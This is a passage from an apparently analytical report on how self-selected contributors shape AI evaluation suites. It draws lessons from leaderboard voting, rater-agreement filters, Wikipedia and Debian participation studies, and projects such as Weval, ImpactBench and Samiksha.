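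A direct comparison of the two leaderboards wouldn't isolate the effect of who votes. HUMAINE required at least three messages, while a visitor to Arena can vote after one. The topics differed too, and Jung and colleagues found that topic alone can move a model many places. The way Arena runs its site also matters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Arena had quietly retired 205 models, compared with 47 that it officially listed as retired, and that training on Arena's data made a model much better at a closely related test. To isolate the effect of the voters, researchers would have to show the same pairs of answers to Arena's visitors and to a quota sample in the same month, which nobody seems to have done.

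Chiang and colleagues reported in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that visitors' votes agreed well with those of expert raters. This is good evidence that the votes aren't careless, but experts in AI may share the visitors' tastes. Petrova and colleagues work for a company that sells access to participants, so a finding that self-selected crowds are misleading suits its business. Their own participants were also self-selected, since all of them had signed up for paid online studies. Quotas can ensure that enough participants are over 55, but not that they resemble people over 55 who would never join such a site.

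Neither method reveals much about safety. When HUMAINE's participants compared two models on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of the results were ties, compared with 10% when they chose an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues think ordinary conversations rarely bring up situations in which the models would behave differently. A representative group of people chatting about everyday topics would probably not find out what a chatbot says to someone in crisis.

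### What an agreement filter keeps

Organizers must decide what to do when raters disagree. The developers interviewed by Li and colleagues were split over whether disagreement is a flaw or a meaningful result. Organizers commonly use an agreement filter, which drops any item on which too few raters give the same verdict.

Suppose ten people judge the reply about a missed tablet that doesn't ask which medicine it is. An item stays in the suite only if at least 80% of them agree. Eight of the raters take no regular medicine, and the other two take several every day. These numbers are invented.

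| Eight raters without regular medicine | Two raters with several medicines | Largest share in agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pass it | Both fail it | 80% | Kept, marked "pass" |
| Seven pass it, one fails it | Both fail it | 70% | Dropped |
| Five pass it, three fail it | Both fail it | 50% | Dropped |
| Four pass it, four fail it | One passes it, one fails it | 50% | Dropped |

If all eight agree, the item is kept with their verdict, and if they split five to three or four to four, it is dropped. The other two can affect the result only when the eight split seven to one or six to two. The verdict of those two becomes the official answer only if at least six of the eight share it.

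The filter keeps the item on which the groups disagree completely and removes the one on which both groups are divided in the same way. If there were five raters from each group, complete disagreement between the groups would mean 50% agreement, and the filter would remove that item too. The suite's contents therefore depend on how many raters the organizers recruited from each group. Someone who sees only the finished suite will find high agreement and no record of the objection.

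The case for filtering is that unfiltered labels may be mostly noise, because people misread questions, hurry and press the wrong button. If every rater knows the right answer but makes a random mistake 10% of the time, at least eight of the ten will answer correctly on 93% of items, so the filter loses little. If an item is so confusing that everyone guesses between two answers, at least eight will agree only 11% of the time, so the filter removes about 89% of such items. Without the filter, models would be graded against random labels on those items.

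Random mistakes should not follow group lines, however, so organizers can check whether chance explains the disagreement. With the same 10% error rate, all eight raters in one group would be right and both raters in the other wrong on about one item in 230. If that happened on one item in 20, chance would be a poor explanation. It still wouldn't prove a difference in values, since the two raters might have misunderstood the instructions in the same way.

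Asking raters for reasons helps distinguish these cases. In *STAR*, when two raters gave very different verdicts, a third read both explanations before giving another, and the researchers kept all three verdicts. Some disagreements were about the rule itself, such as whether a fictional story containing stereotypes counts as promoting them. An organizer can fix such disagreements by rewriting the rule.

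It is hard to remove careless raters without also removing some sincere ones. Aroyo and colleagues dropped people who worked suspiciously fast or gave all 350 conversations the same label. Most of these people probably weren't paying attention, but someone who sincerely thought every conversation was safe would also have been dropped. The researchers say that telling sincere disagreement from error needs more work.

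An organizer can also keep the disputed item and publish each group's pass rate beside it. For the missed tablet, the rates would be 100% among people without regular medicine and 0% among people with several. A hospital could then decide whose judgment mattered for its patients. With only two raters in the second group, the 0% would be very uncertain, so the organizer would need to recruit more. The organizer would also have to record who the raters were, which most of the benchmark papers that Kraft and colleagues audited did not do.

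## What Wikipedia and open-source software show about volunteer production

Few evaluation suites record who contributed to them, but Wikipedia and open-source projects keep histories of their articles and code. For about two decades, researchers have used these histories to study what volunteers work on when nobody assigns the work. These volunteers write encyclopedia articles and software, so the findings apply to test authors only by analogy.

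### Who edits Wikipedia

Wikipedia still relies largely on volunteer editors (Pew Research Center, 2026). In recent surveys by the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the site, roughly four in five editors have been men. These surveys are voluntary, however, so, as with the questionnaire for OpenAssistant's volunteers, the people who answer may differ from those who don't.

In *The Wikipedia Gender Gap Revisited*, Hill and Shaw (2013) tried to correct for bias in who answered a 2008 survey, which appeared as a notice on every Wikipedia page. About 179,000 people answered, or 0.4% of visitors, and only 12.7% of the editors among them were women. Native Russian speakers made up 24.3% of respondents, though the Russian edition had only 2.5% of Wikipedia's readers, a clear sign that the sample was skewed.

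The correction was possible because the notice had reached readers as well as editors, and Pew had asked a representative sample of American adults about Wikipedia less than two months later. Hill and Shaw worked in four steps:

1. They compared American readers in the two surveys. Women made up 49.0% of readers in Pew's sample but only 39.9% in the voluntary one.
2. They combined the two samples and estimated how likely each kind of reader was to answer the voluntary survey, given age, gender, education, immigrant and student status, marriage and children. Women had about 27% lower odds of answering than otherwise similar men.
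3. They gave each respondent a weight equal to one divided by that probability. Someone from a group in which one person in 1,000 answered would stand for 1,000 people.
4. They applied these weights to the editors, for whom no representative survey existed.

Women had 27% lower odds of answering the voluntary survey than similar men, so adjusting for gender alone means counting each woman about 1.36 times. Among American editors, the survey had 17.8 women for every 82.2 men. Multiplying the women by 1.36 gives 24.2, which is 22.7% of the new total. Hill and Shaw's full calculation also gives 22.7%. For editors worldwide, their calculation raises the estimated share of women from 12.7% to 16.1% and the share with children from 14.4% to 25.3%.

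Step four assumes that the traits that made readers less likely to answer had the same effect on editors, and the data can't test this. Women who edit Wikipedia might be unusually committed to it, and so more willing than male editors to fill in a survey. In that case the original 17.8% would be too high, and the correction would increase the error. The worldwide figure is even less reliable because it applies a pattern found among American readers to everyone, including the many Russians.

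OpenAssistant's organizers couldn't have made this correction, because they surveyed only contributors. An evaluation suite's organizers could, if they showed every visitor to the project's website the same short questionnaire and had independent information about those visitors. Hill and Shaw urged Wikipedia to keep surveying readers with the same questions as editors. The Wikimedia Foundation surveyed readers in 11 languages in 2025, but the results could support a new correction only if readers and editors were asked the same questions and invited in the same way.

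### Where people drop out

Women may be a small share of Wikipedia editors because they don't want to edit, or because fewer of them reach the point of deciding whether to. Shaw and Hargittai (2018), in *The Pipeline of Online Participation Inequalities*, separated these explanations by treating participation as a series of stages: a person must hear of Wikipedia, visit it, learn that anyone can edit it, and then make an edit.

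*Why people don't contribute to Wikipedia*, a review by Redi, Page and colleagues (2018), describes a survey of about 1,500 American adults. In the survey, 83% of internet users had visited Wikipedia, but only 68% knew that they could edit it. Younger people and those with more education or better internet skills were more likely to get through every stage on the way to editing. Income and race predicted who got through the early stages, but not who edited. A gender gap appeared only in the later stages, where women were less likely than men to know that they could edit and to do so.

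These stages can be added to the simple model of a test suite, in which 1% of engineers and 0.005% of everyone else joined. The percentages below are invented, and each is a share of the people who passed the previous stage.

| Stage | Engineers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Have heard of the suite | 40% | 0.5% |
| Have looked at it | 50% | 20% |
| Know that they can contribute | 50% | 50% |
| Contribute | 10% | 10% |
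| Share who take part | 1% | 0.005% |

Engineers are 200 times as likely as outsiders to take part, but the two groups are equally likely to contribute once they know they can. A friendlier review process might double that second rate for outsiders, which would raise their participation to 0.01%. Telling ten times as many outsiders that the suite exists would instead raise it to 0.05%, if the newcomers were as interested as those who had already heard of it. Shaw and Hargittai similarly concluded that changing the culture among Wikipedia's existing editors would not close its participation gaps.

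Lack of awareness is probably a much larger obstacle for test suites than for Wikipedia. Most internet users have visited Wikipedia, but very few pharmacists have heard of Inspect Evals.

### Whether the makeup of editors changes the articles

*WP:Clubhouse?* (Lam, Uduwage and colleagues, 2011) studied 113,848 English Wikipedia editors who had stated their gender on the site. Women were 16.1% of those who started in 2009 but made only 9.0% of that group's edits. (Hill and Shaw's worldwide estimate is also 16.1%, but it covers a different population and the match is probably chance.) Only 2.8% of all editors had stated a gender, so the results apply to editors in general only if the other 97.2% follow much the same pattern.

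Men and women worked on different subjects. In an older dataset, women were 7.6% of all editors, but 10.7% of those who specialized in articles about people and 10.4% in the arts, compared with 5.2% in science and 3.7% in geography.

Lam and colleagues tested whether this affected coverage by comparing the lengths of articles, since longer ones tend to get better quality ratings. Articles with the highest proportion of female editors averaged 28,434 bytes, and those with the lowest averaged 33,301. Articles in between were the longest, averaging 36,511 bytes, perhaps because they interested both men and women.

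The comparison of films is more convincing, because it classified subjects without using Wikipedia data. The researchers took ratings of 5,850 films from MovieLens, a recommendation site, and calculated the share of each film's raters who were women. They then compared films of similar popularity, age and average rating. In their model, a film whose audience was much more male than usual (by two standard deviations) had an article about 40% longer than the average film's. A film whose audience was more female than usual by the same amount had an article about 15% shorter.

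The gap disappeared for the most prominent subjects. Articles about women who had won a Nobel Prize or an Academy Award for acting were about as long as articles about male winners. If evaluation suites follow the same pattern, tests for famous dangers such as biological weapons will exist no matter who volunteers, and contributors' backgrounds will matter more for ordinary subjects such as missed doses of medicine.

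Lam and colleagues found what one would expect if people write about what interests them, but they didn't show that recruiting women would lengthen the shorter articles. Films with mostly female audiences may also have received less coverage in newspapers and books, which would leave editors of either gender with less to cite.

Other editors also reversed more of women's first edits than men's (7.0% versus 5.0%, excluding repairs of vandalism). The difference disappeared after the first seven edits. A reversal made newcomers more likely to leave, by about the same amount for men and women. The data can't show whether editors were harsher on women or whether new women and men tended to make different kinds of edits.

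A skewed group of volunteers doesn't always produce worse work. *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2019) estimated Wikipedia editors' politics from how much they contributed to conservative and liberal subjects. Articles with editors from both sides were higher quality than articles whose editors leaned the same way. The difference was clearest for politics but also appeared for social issues and science. The mixed groups had longer discussions and referred more often to Wikipedia's rules.

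People with strong political opinions are a self-selected group, but they wrote good articles when their opponents edited the same page. The study is observational, and important subjects may attract both politically mixed editors and more careful work. Its explanation also depends on people arguing over a shared text. In many evaluation suites, one person writes an item and one or two others review it, so a conservative and a liberal contributor might never see each other's rubrics. Organizers who hope for the same benefit would need to have them write a rubric together.

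### Biographies that reviewers question

Wikipedia's volunteers also decide what to remove. A person normally qualifies for a biography only if reliable, independent sources have covered them in depth, a requirement called notability. Any editor who doubts that the person meets it can nominate the article for deletion, and others then discuss whether to keep it.

In March 2014, someone created a Wikipedia article about Donna Strickland, a physicist who had helped invent a technique used in high-powered lasers. Another editor flagged it within six minutes, and it was soon removed. Strickland won the Nobel Prize four years later. Tripodi (2021) opens *Ms. Categorized* with this case and argues that it fits a pattern. She collected all 22,174 biographies of men and women nominated for deletion on the English Wikipedia between January 2017 and February 2020.

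Women were the subjects of 16.8% of Wikipedia biographies in 2017 and 18.3% in 2020, but more than 25% of the biographies nominated for deletion in a typical month, according to Hickey's *Francesca Tripodi on Wikipedia's gender gap*. If the shares were 18% and 25%, a woman's biography was about 1.5 times as likely to be nominated as a man's.

Tripodi looked closely at biographies that editors nominated for deletion and then decided to keep. The subjects met the standard for inclusion, so the nominations were mistakes, and she found that editors made this mistake more often with women. This is a useful way to study gatekeeping because it compares reviewers' first impressions with what they conclude after looking at the evidence.

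Comparing biographies nominated for deletion with all biographies ignores how old the articles are. Campaigns have added many articles about women in recent years, and new articles may attract more scrutiny whoever they are about. *Survival of the Notable* (2024) accounts for age by tracking how long each article lasts before someone nominates it. Biographies of women were still nominated sooner, although editors took longer to agree on deleting them.

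The evidence on final deletion decisions is mixed. A study of about 6,300 deletion discussions by Adams and colleagues, cited by Tripodi, found that articles about female academics were no more likely to be deleted. *"Too Soon" to Count?*, a later study by Lemieux, Zhang and Tripodi, found otherwise. According to a summary by CITAP, a research center at the University of North Carolina, a strong online presence predicted whether editors would keep a white male academic's page. Pages about women and people of color were more likely to be deleted even when their subjects had an equal or greater online presence.

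The notability rule resembles Inspect Evals' preference for tests that researchers have already published or adopted. Under both rules, reviewers don't have to judge importance, but they inherit the choices of whoever decided what to publish. Reviewers can also apply such a rule unevenly. A suite's organizers could check for this by adapting Tripodi's method. They would count how often reviewers reject a test and then accept it on appeal, and compare the rates across subjects and contributors. This requires a record of rejected submissions, which a public repository keeps automatically if tests are submitted as pull requests.

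### What readers want and what editors write

A company that makes something few people want will usually notice from its sales. Wikipedia's editors have no sales to go by, and most say they edit for enjoyment or because they believe in free information. *Misalignment Between Supply and Demand of Quality Content in Peer Production Communities* (Warncke-Wang, Ranjan and colleagues, 2015) measured the gap between what editors work on and what readers look up.

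Wikipedia's editors grade their own articles. The English edition has seven grades, from a "stub" of a paragraph or two to a "featured article", which must be thorough and professional. Featured articles numbered 4,353 in data collected in 2014. If editors had put their effort exactly where readers wanted it, these would have been the 4,353 most-read articles, with the next grade going to the next most-read articles, and so on down to the stubs.

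Only 218 of the featured articles, or 5%, were among the 4,353 most-read. If grades had matched popularity, almost half of the featured articles would have been in the bottom two grades. Of the most-read articles, 852, including "Wedding", had the second-lowest grade. Across the English, French, Russian and Portuguese editions, 42.7% of page views went to articles at least two grades below the one that matched their popularity.

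That percentage makes Wikipedia sound worse than it is. The standard is relative, so an article can be adequate and still fall two grades short. A page view may also come from someone who wanted only a date from the first paragraph. But more than half of the very popular articles that lacked the top grade had steady traffic, so sudden interest from news events doesn't fully explain the shortfall.

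Wikipedia articles about countries, pop music, the internet, religion and psychology were especially likely to fall short of demand. Cricket, tropical cyclones, fungi and battleships had more high-quality articles than readers seemed to need. Ten of the featured articles were about players on Australia's 1948 cricket tour of England.

Military history appears on both lists, which helps to separate interest from expertise. Its volunteers had produced 404 featured articles that few people read, while 179 of the most-read military history articles, such as those on NATO and the Vietnam War, still needed work. These editors knew the subject and how to write a featured article. They presumably preferred writing about battleships, or found it easier, since an article about one ship has a clear end and attracts fewer disputes. Recruiting more experts in military history wouldn't necessarily have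 improved the Vietnam War article.

Champion and Hill (2025), in *Countering Underproduction of Peer Produced Goods*, followed more than 13,000 Wikipedia contributors through 42.6 million edits and found that they moved toward popular but low-quality articles as they gained experience. The shift wasn't steady. In a separate sample of edits from people with accounts, those with around 150 previous edits tended to work on the least neglected articles. Experience explained less than half a percent of the variation in which articles a given person chose. Keeping volunteers for longer should therefore help neglected articles somewhat, but most volunteers leave after a few edits.

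Readers can also signal what they need by editing. Warncke-Wang and colleagues cite research by the economic sociologist Andreea Gorbatai, who found that popular articles attract more edits from novices, and that these edits tend to lower quality while those of experienced editors raise it. In *The Paradox of Novice Contributions to Collective Production* (Gorbatai, 2014), she identifies a social mechanism through which producers learn what consumers need. If an expert can learn from a clumsy edit that somebody cares about the page, even bad contributions have some use. A dissatisfied patient can't send a comparable signal about a test that nobody has written, because there is no page to edit.

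### Who writes open-source software

Surveys of open-source contributors find an even smaller share of women than surveys of Wikipedia's editors do. In GitHub's 2017 survey of about 5,500 people, 95% were men and 3% were women. A 2020 survey by the Linux Foundation and researchers at Harvard found that 91% of its roughly 1,200 respondents were men. Both surveys relied on people who chose to answer, and there was no representative survey to correct the results against.

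About half of respondents to the 2020 survey had employers who paid them to contribute, which means much open-source work isn't volunteer work in the usual sense. Even so, money ranked low among their stated motives, well below needing a feature and enjoying the work. They spent only about 2% of their contributing time on security, although a security flaw can affect everyone who uses the software. Paying people doesn't by itself direct them to the most important tasks, especially if their employers care mainly about new features.

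Motives also vary between groups. *What Motivates Whom?* (2026) surveyed 85 newcomers to open source. Women were more likely than men to give learning as a strong motive, and people in Africa were more likely to do so than people in the Americas. Helping others mattered more to Europeans than to people in the Americas. The regional groups are small, so some of these differences may not appear in a larger sample. Still, they suggest that offering training would attract different volunteers than appealing to public spirit would.

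Open-source contributors have become more spread out across countries but still cluster within them. *The Geography of Open Source Software* (Wachs et al., 2022) located more than half a million active GitHub users in early 2021. Compared with 2010, a larger share lived in Asia, Latin America and Eastern Europe. Within countries, they were much more concentrated in a few regions than high-tech workers in general. An evaluation suite could therefore have contributors from 50 countries who nearly all live in large cities, and few of them could judge whether a chatbot's advice makes sense for someone two hours from the nearest pharmacy.

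In *Gender Differences and Bias in Open Source*, Terrell and colleagues (2017) studied whether reviewers treated men's and women's code differently. They inferred many GitHub users' genders from linked social media profiles. Project owners accepted about 79% of women's pull requests and 75% of men's. Among people new to a project, women had a higher acceptance rate than men when their profiles didn't reveal their gender. When gender was visible, acceptance rates were lower for both, but the difference was larger for women, and their rate was below men's.

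Women who stay in a field with so few women may be unusually skilled, which would explain the higher overall rate. People who show their gender may also differ from those who hide it, for example by being less familiar with the site's customs. An experiment that submitted identical code under different names would test this better. Reviewers may also respond to behavior rather than identity. *Interact and React* (2025) cites research by Vedres and Vasarhelyi, who found that GitHub users don't reward the ways women typically interact there, which makes women less likely to continue.

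These results are more relevant to evaluation suites than anything from Wikipedia, because many suites take contributions through pull requests on the same website. A reviewer who doesn't know a contributor may rely on her profile to decide how much to trust her code. Hiding names during the first review would be an easy precaution.

### Important software that gets too little care

In 2014, security researchers announced Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read private data from servers. OpenSSL protects most encrypted web traffic, but *Underproduction* (Champion and Hill, 2021) reports that only four core developers, all volunteers, were maintaining it at the time.

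Champion and Hill call software "underproduced" when its quality is low for its importance. They adapted the method used on Wikipedia to Debian, a free operating system made up of thousands of separate packages. Their measure of quality was how quickly maintainers had resolved 461,656 reported bugs, allowing for how serious each one was. Their measure of importance was how many of about 200,000 computers had the package installed. They ranked 21,902 packages on both, with 1 as the lowest, and calculated

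underproduction = log(importance rank / quality rank)

A package with equal ranks scores 0. One that ranks 20,000th for importance and 2,000th for quality scores log(10), or about 2.3.

At least 4,327 packages, or 20%, were underproduced even after allowing for uncertainty in the quality estimates. The worst was a program that manages a computer's power settings, and 12 of the worst 30 belonged to the systems that draw on-screen windows and menus. These programs have many users, but they interact with so many other parts of the computer that their bugs are hard to fix, so slow repairs may reflect this difficulty as well as neglect.

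Debian's community sees it as a sign of trouble when someone other than the maintainer updates a package, so Champion and Hill checked the measure against these updates. Their model predicts that they happen about ten times as often to one of the most underproduced packages as to one with matching ranks. The check isn't fully independent, since a popular package with slow repairs would attract outside help anyway.

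Adding people didn't seem to solve the problem. A follow-up study, *Sources of Underproduction in Open Source Software* (Champion and Hill, 2024), found that each additional person who had uploaded versions of a package was associated with about 20% higher odds of underproduction. The data come from a single point in time, so people may have joined because the package was already in trouble. The people fixing bugs in underproduced packages were also unusually well connected within Debian, which suggests that the project depends on a few overworked experts. Inspect Evals had a similar shortage of reviewers in 2025, and more submissions would have made it worse.

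After Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation tried to identify the next weak point centrally. It scored packages for risk, had a small team review them by hand, and published a ranked list of 428 projects to show where to send help, according to *Revisiting the 2015 open source census* (2026). Someone has to do this deliberately because, as Champion points out in the Community Data Science Collective's *Detecting At-Risk Software Infrastructure*, volunteers can't easily see which important projects others are neglecting.

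### What should carry over to evaluation suites

The mismatch between effort and need is the finding most likely to apply to open AI evaluations. It appeared in four language editions of Wikipedia and again in Debian, although the volunteers, the product and the measures of quality were all different. In both projects, people chose their own tasks and had no strong signal of what users needed. Contributors to an open evaluation suite usually work under the same conditions, unless the organizers give them a list of what is needed.

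The stages of participation should also apply to open evaluations, since nobody can contribute to a project without hearing of it, but the specific figures won't. Wikipedia's gender gap came mainly from the later stages, while an evaluation suite that hardly anyone has heard of may lose most women and most men at the first stage.

Wikipedia's evidence on how gender affects topic coverage is harder to apply to AI evaluations. Lam and colleagues found gender differences large enough to affect the length of articles about films, but evaluation suites cover different subjects, and their contributors often have much more similar training. A female security engineer may write tests that resemble her male colleagues' more than a female pharmacist's.

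Evaluation suites also lack some of the ways Wikipedia and open-source software recover from their volunteers' blind spots. A reader who finds a mistake in a Wikipedia article can fix it in a minute, and users can report a program that crashes. Serious flaws can still go unnoticed, as Heartbleed did for more than two years, but that flaw was in public code where an expert could find it. When a suite has no question about missed medication doses, the omission causes no error and every model still gets a score. A patient who receives bad advice may never realize it, and if she does, she will probably complain to the chatbot's developer, not to the maintainers of a suite she has never heard of.

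Having too many contributions on one topic also does more harm in an evaluation suite than in Wikipedia. Extra articles about cricketers don't make the article on weddings worse, but in a suite that counts every item equally, extra coding questions reduce the share of the total score that comes from medical ones.

Good work also stays useful longer in an encyclopedia than in a test suite. A thorough article on fungi needs only occasional updates, but a test becomes much less useful for comparing leading models once they all pass it or have seen its answers in training. A suite that once covered a topic well can therefore come to cover it poorly, even if no one removes a question.

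Open evaluation suites are easier to oversee than Wikipedia because they are much smaller. The English Wikipedia has millions of articles, and no editor could read them all or tell thousands of volunteers what to write. The maintainers of a suite with 200 items can read the whole list in an afternoon, notice that it has few questions about medicine, and pay a pharmacist to write 20 more. But this central control also makes the maintainers' own blind spots matter more. If six maintainers with backgrounds in software don't think to ask about missed doses of medication, there may be nobody else in a position to notice the omission.

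### Measuring supply and demand in a suite

Champion and Hill's method would work for an evaluation suite with a few changes. Organizers would first need a list of topics drawn from what people ask chatbots, because a list drawn from the suite itself would omit any topic the suite doesn't cover.

They would then measure supply and demand for each topic. A simple measure of supply is the number of items that still pass an expert check and that some current models fail. Demand could be the topic's share of real conversations. They could rank the topics on both measures and compare the ranks with the same formula. The table shows this for an invented suite of 200 items, where 5 is the highest rank.

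| Topic | Items | Sound, useful items | Share of users' questions | Demand rank | Supply rank | Underproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 20 | 10 | 30% | 5 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Household advice | 15 | 12 | 25% | 4 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Law | 25 | 15 | 15% | 2 | 3 | −0.4 |
| Coding | 100 | 90 | 20% | 3 | 5 | −0.5 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 38 | 10% | 1 | 4 | −1.4 |

Health has more items than household advice, but half of its items are faulty or out of date. This leaves health with the largest shortage, which a count of topics alone would not have shown.

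Frequency is a poor measure of importance for rare but dangerous subjects such as self-harm. Organizers could multiply each topic's share by a score for how serious a wrong answer would be. Suppose they give health a 5, law a 3, coding a 2, and household advice and mathematics a 1. Law then rises to second place in demand and has a slight shortage (0.3), while household advice falls to fourth and no longer has one. Health is still the most neglected topic. A panel of engineers might choose different scores from a panel of nurses, so it would be sensible to publish the scores and show which shortages remain when the scores change.

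Inspect Evals listed 14 coding evaluations in June 2026 and only three that were mainly about medicine, while HUMAINE's participants talked about health more than five times as often as they asked for technical assistance. This comparison gives only a rough idea of what the method might find, since evaluations vary enormously in size and people chatting for a survey aren't at work. But a gap this wide would justify checking whether the three medical evaluations cover what patients ask.

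AI companies hold most of the better data on what people want from chatbots, because they have the records of real conversations. But people who have learned that a chatbot doesn't understand their language or local customs may stop asking, so the records could make their questions look unimportant. Organizers could also collect questions from places where people already go for help, such as pharmacies, legal advice centers and school offices.

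The ranks are also relative, as Champion and Hill acknowledge of theirs. If a suite covered every topic badly, the method would still identify only the worst-covered ones. For subjects where mistakes are dangerous, organizers would also need an absolute minimum number of items. For example, it takes 59 independent items to have a 95% chance of catching a model that gives harmful advice one time in 20.

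## Attempts to change who contributes

A list of neglected topics helps a suite only if somebody writes the missing items. Organizers have tried to attract new authors with easier tools, open calls, pay, different acceptance rules and recruitment campaigns. They rarely publish contributor counts from before and after these efforts, so it is usually easier to tell what was written than which authors the efforts attracted.

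### Easier tools

Weval is the most direct attempt to let people who don't program write tests. Contributors can enter questions and criteria in an online editor and run them on models for free, according to the Weval documentation. Weval's *A Platform to Build and Share AI Evaluations* explains that they can then share the results privately or propose the test for the public site. Maintainers review proposals on GitHub. The instructions guide newcomers through each step in the browser, but they still have to use a site built for programmers.

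The editor suits the pharmacist's question about a missed tablet because she can see how models answer before deciding whether her criteria make sense. The format also accepts alternative sets of criteria, so a response could pass either by telling the patient to take today's tablet as usual or by first asking which medicine it is, which would settle one of her disagreements with her colleagues.

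Weval strongly encourages contributors to take their criteria from an authoritative source, such as a statute, a human rights charter or an industry's best practice, and to write the criteria before the question. This makes a rubric easier to check and less dependent on its author's opinions, but it also lets the institutions that publish such documents largely decide what counts as a good answer. A tenants' group, for example, could easily test whether a chatbot states eviction law correctly, but would find it harder to write a test based on what its members have learned about landlords who ignore that law.

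The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* describes several groups that built tests with Weval in 2025. Civil society organizations in Sri Lanka tested models on practical questions about local elections and found that most gave generic, irrelevant answers. SimPPL tested models' advice on reproductive and maternal health in three Indian languages, with questions that 20 medical professionals had reviewed. Mental health professionals helped write a test about suicidality, child safety and psychotic symptoms.

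All of these contributors worked through organizations that had partnered with the Collective Intelligence Project. Its review of the year doesn't report how many people found the editor on their own and had a test accepted, so the partnerships may deserve more credit than the software. The review also credits Weval with influencing how AI companies tuned and released their models, but doesn't name any model that changed.

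AI4Math changed where contributors came from and the language they wrote in, but not the subject. Latin American students, from undergraduates to PhD candidates, wrote 105 university-level mathematics problems in Spanish as part of a mentorship program. They reviewed each other's work, wrote step-by-step solutions, and tried the problems on GPT-4 to remove trivial ones. Mathematics was already the largest subject in Humanity's Last Exam, which used a similar difficulty check.

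Students in Bogotá who are asked for mathematics problems with one clear answer will write much the same kind of problem as students in Boston, so organizers who want new topics have to ask for them. A benchmark written in Spanish is still useful, because running the same problems in Spanish and English can show whether a model reasons worse in one language.

### An open call for experts

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, describe a suite that tests whether chatbots support or undermine their users' wellbeing. After a two-day workshop, the organizers issued an open call, aimed particularly at experts and organizations they already knew of. A submission has three parts:

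1. A justification, which defines the behavior, relates it to earlier research and cites evidence that it matters.
2. A scenario, which describes the user, what the chatbot knows about that person, and one or more messages that should bring out the behavior.
3. Scoring criteria, in the form of instructions for a judge model, with example responses that do and don't show the behavior.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that contributors need no technical expertise in building benchmarks. Contributors don't need to program, but they do need to know the research literature and write precise instructions for a language model. A clinical researcher could do this, and the pharmacist perhaps could with help. A patient who had received bad advice probably couldn't, although the organizers also want proposals from affected communities.

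The organizers also adapted existing tests. At least 13 of the suite's 26 component benchmarks were already in use elsewhere, so the open call can account for at most half of the suite. Nine of the existing benchmarks came from Weval, and their reuse is a sign of adoption, which many open tests never achieve.

### When a model drafts the test

Language models did most of the writing in ImpactBench. Claude Opus 5 drafted the metrics, each of which describes one behavior to look for, and in-house experts revised, merged or removed them. For each of the 809 metrics, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged the conversations.

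This can widen participation. A clinician who contributes one well-defined concern gets six scenarios, each tested on ten models, for a total of 60 scored conversations. Writing and running those by hand would take far more time than most clinicians have.

The danger is that models fill in whatever the clinician left out. If she asks only for "safe advice about missed doses", the model that writes the scenario determines whether the patient is calm or frightened, whether he knows the name of his medicine, and whether he can afford to see a doctor. Ten in-house experts reviewed scenarios for 85 of the metrics, and 76% of their ratings were in the top half of a four-point scale. They could recognize an unrealistic patient, but it is much harder to notice that a certain kind of patient is missing from the scenarios.

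In the outside review, the majority of experts agreed with the judge model's final judgments in 83.3% of cases. This is evidence that the judge can apply a written criterion, but it doesn't show that the criterion captures what its contributor cared about. The project's own experts checked the drafted metrics against their sources, but sending each draft back to the person who proposed it would be a better safeguard. Organizers could also ask some contributors to write a few scenarios before seeing the model's, then check what the model had left out.

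Models can also stand in for people in a discussion. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had AI agents interview people and then represent them in debates about AI safety budgets. Most of the 746 participants preferred to take part themselves, but they preferred an agent to giving their views to a single AI model. The agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between using a single model and taking part directly.

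Two results from the same project's simulations are less encouraging. Agents had more influence when their instructions told them to write longer messages or cooperate less, so people who are good at prompting would be better represented. And when agents for simulated people drafted a policy in ordinary language, they always agreed as early as possible. Disagreement lasted only when the researchers made the agents divide a fixed budget. A panel of simulated patients might approve almost any rubric just as readily.

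### Paying people to write questions

Samiksha, an Indian project described in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025), hired people from the communities it wanted to cover. The team first interviewed five health organizations about what people ask and what a good answer looks like. They drew eight themes from the interviews, such as maternal health and elderly care. Fifteen native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam then wrote about 50 questions each, for 10 rupees (about 11 US cents) per question.

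The 810 questions are unlike those in a medical board exam. One writer had heard that women who wear jeans at night are less likely to have children, and asked if that was true. Another had diabetes but didn't feel like taking tablets. A third asked what to do when older women at home say to breastfeed a newborn immediately but the hospital's doctors prevent it.

The writers were between 19 and 36, but care of the elderly got its full share of questions because the organizers divided the work evenly among the themes. This is an easy way to keep the writers' ages from determining coverage, but it can't fully replace older writers, who might ask about their own care instead of a parent's. The group was also less varied than "community" suggests, since all 15 used chatbots regularly and only one had no education beyond high school.

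Hamna and colleagues chose not to write reference answers because they had limited access to experts' time and thought a single correct answer would bring back the institutional biases they wanted to avoid. This makes sense for the question about the doctors and the older women, where a good answer depends partly on the family, but less so for a factual question such as whether papaya leaves help with dengue fever. Paid workers judged accuracy by whether an answer seemed correct from general knowledge, so a confidently stated but false answer could get full marks if many people believe it.

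Replacing those workers with models would have changed the result. Human raters preferred the answers of Qwen3, a Chinese model, while GPT-4o gave higher scores to those of Sarvam-M, an Indian model. The two judge models' scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only 0.13 with the human scores. Noise in the human ratings may explain some of that weak correlation, but it is still a reason to be wary of a suite in which people from a community write the questions and a model grades the answers.

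The project has since grown to more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and over 100,000 human evaluations, according to the Collective Intelligence Project. This suggests that paid recruitment can work at a much larger scale than a pilot.

### Asking a sample of the public

Other organizers have recruited a cross-section of the public to write rules for models. In the best-known early attempt, in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans to help write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a chatbot. These principles define good behavior much as a rubric does, though they are not test items.

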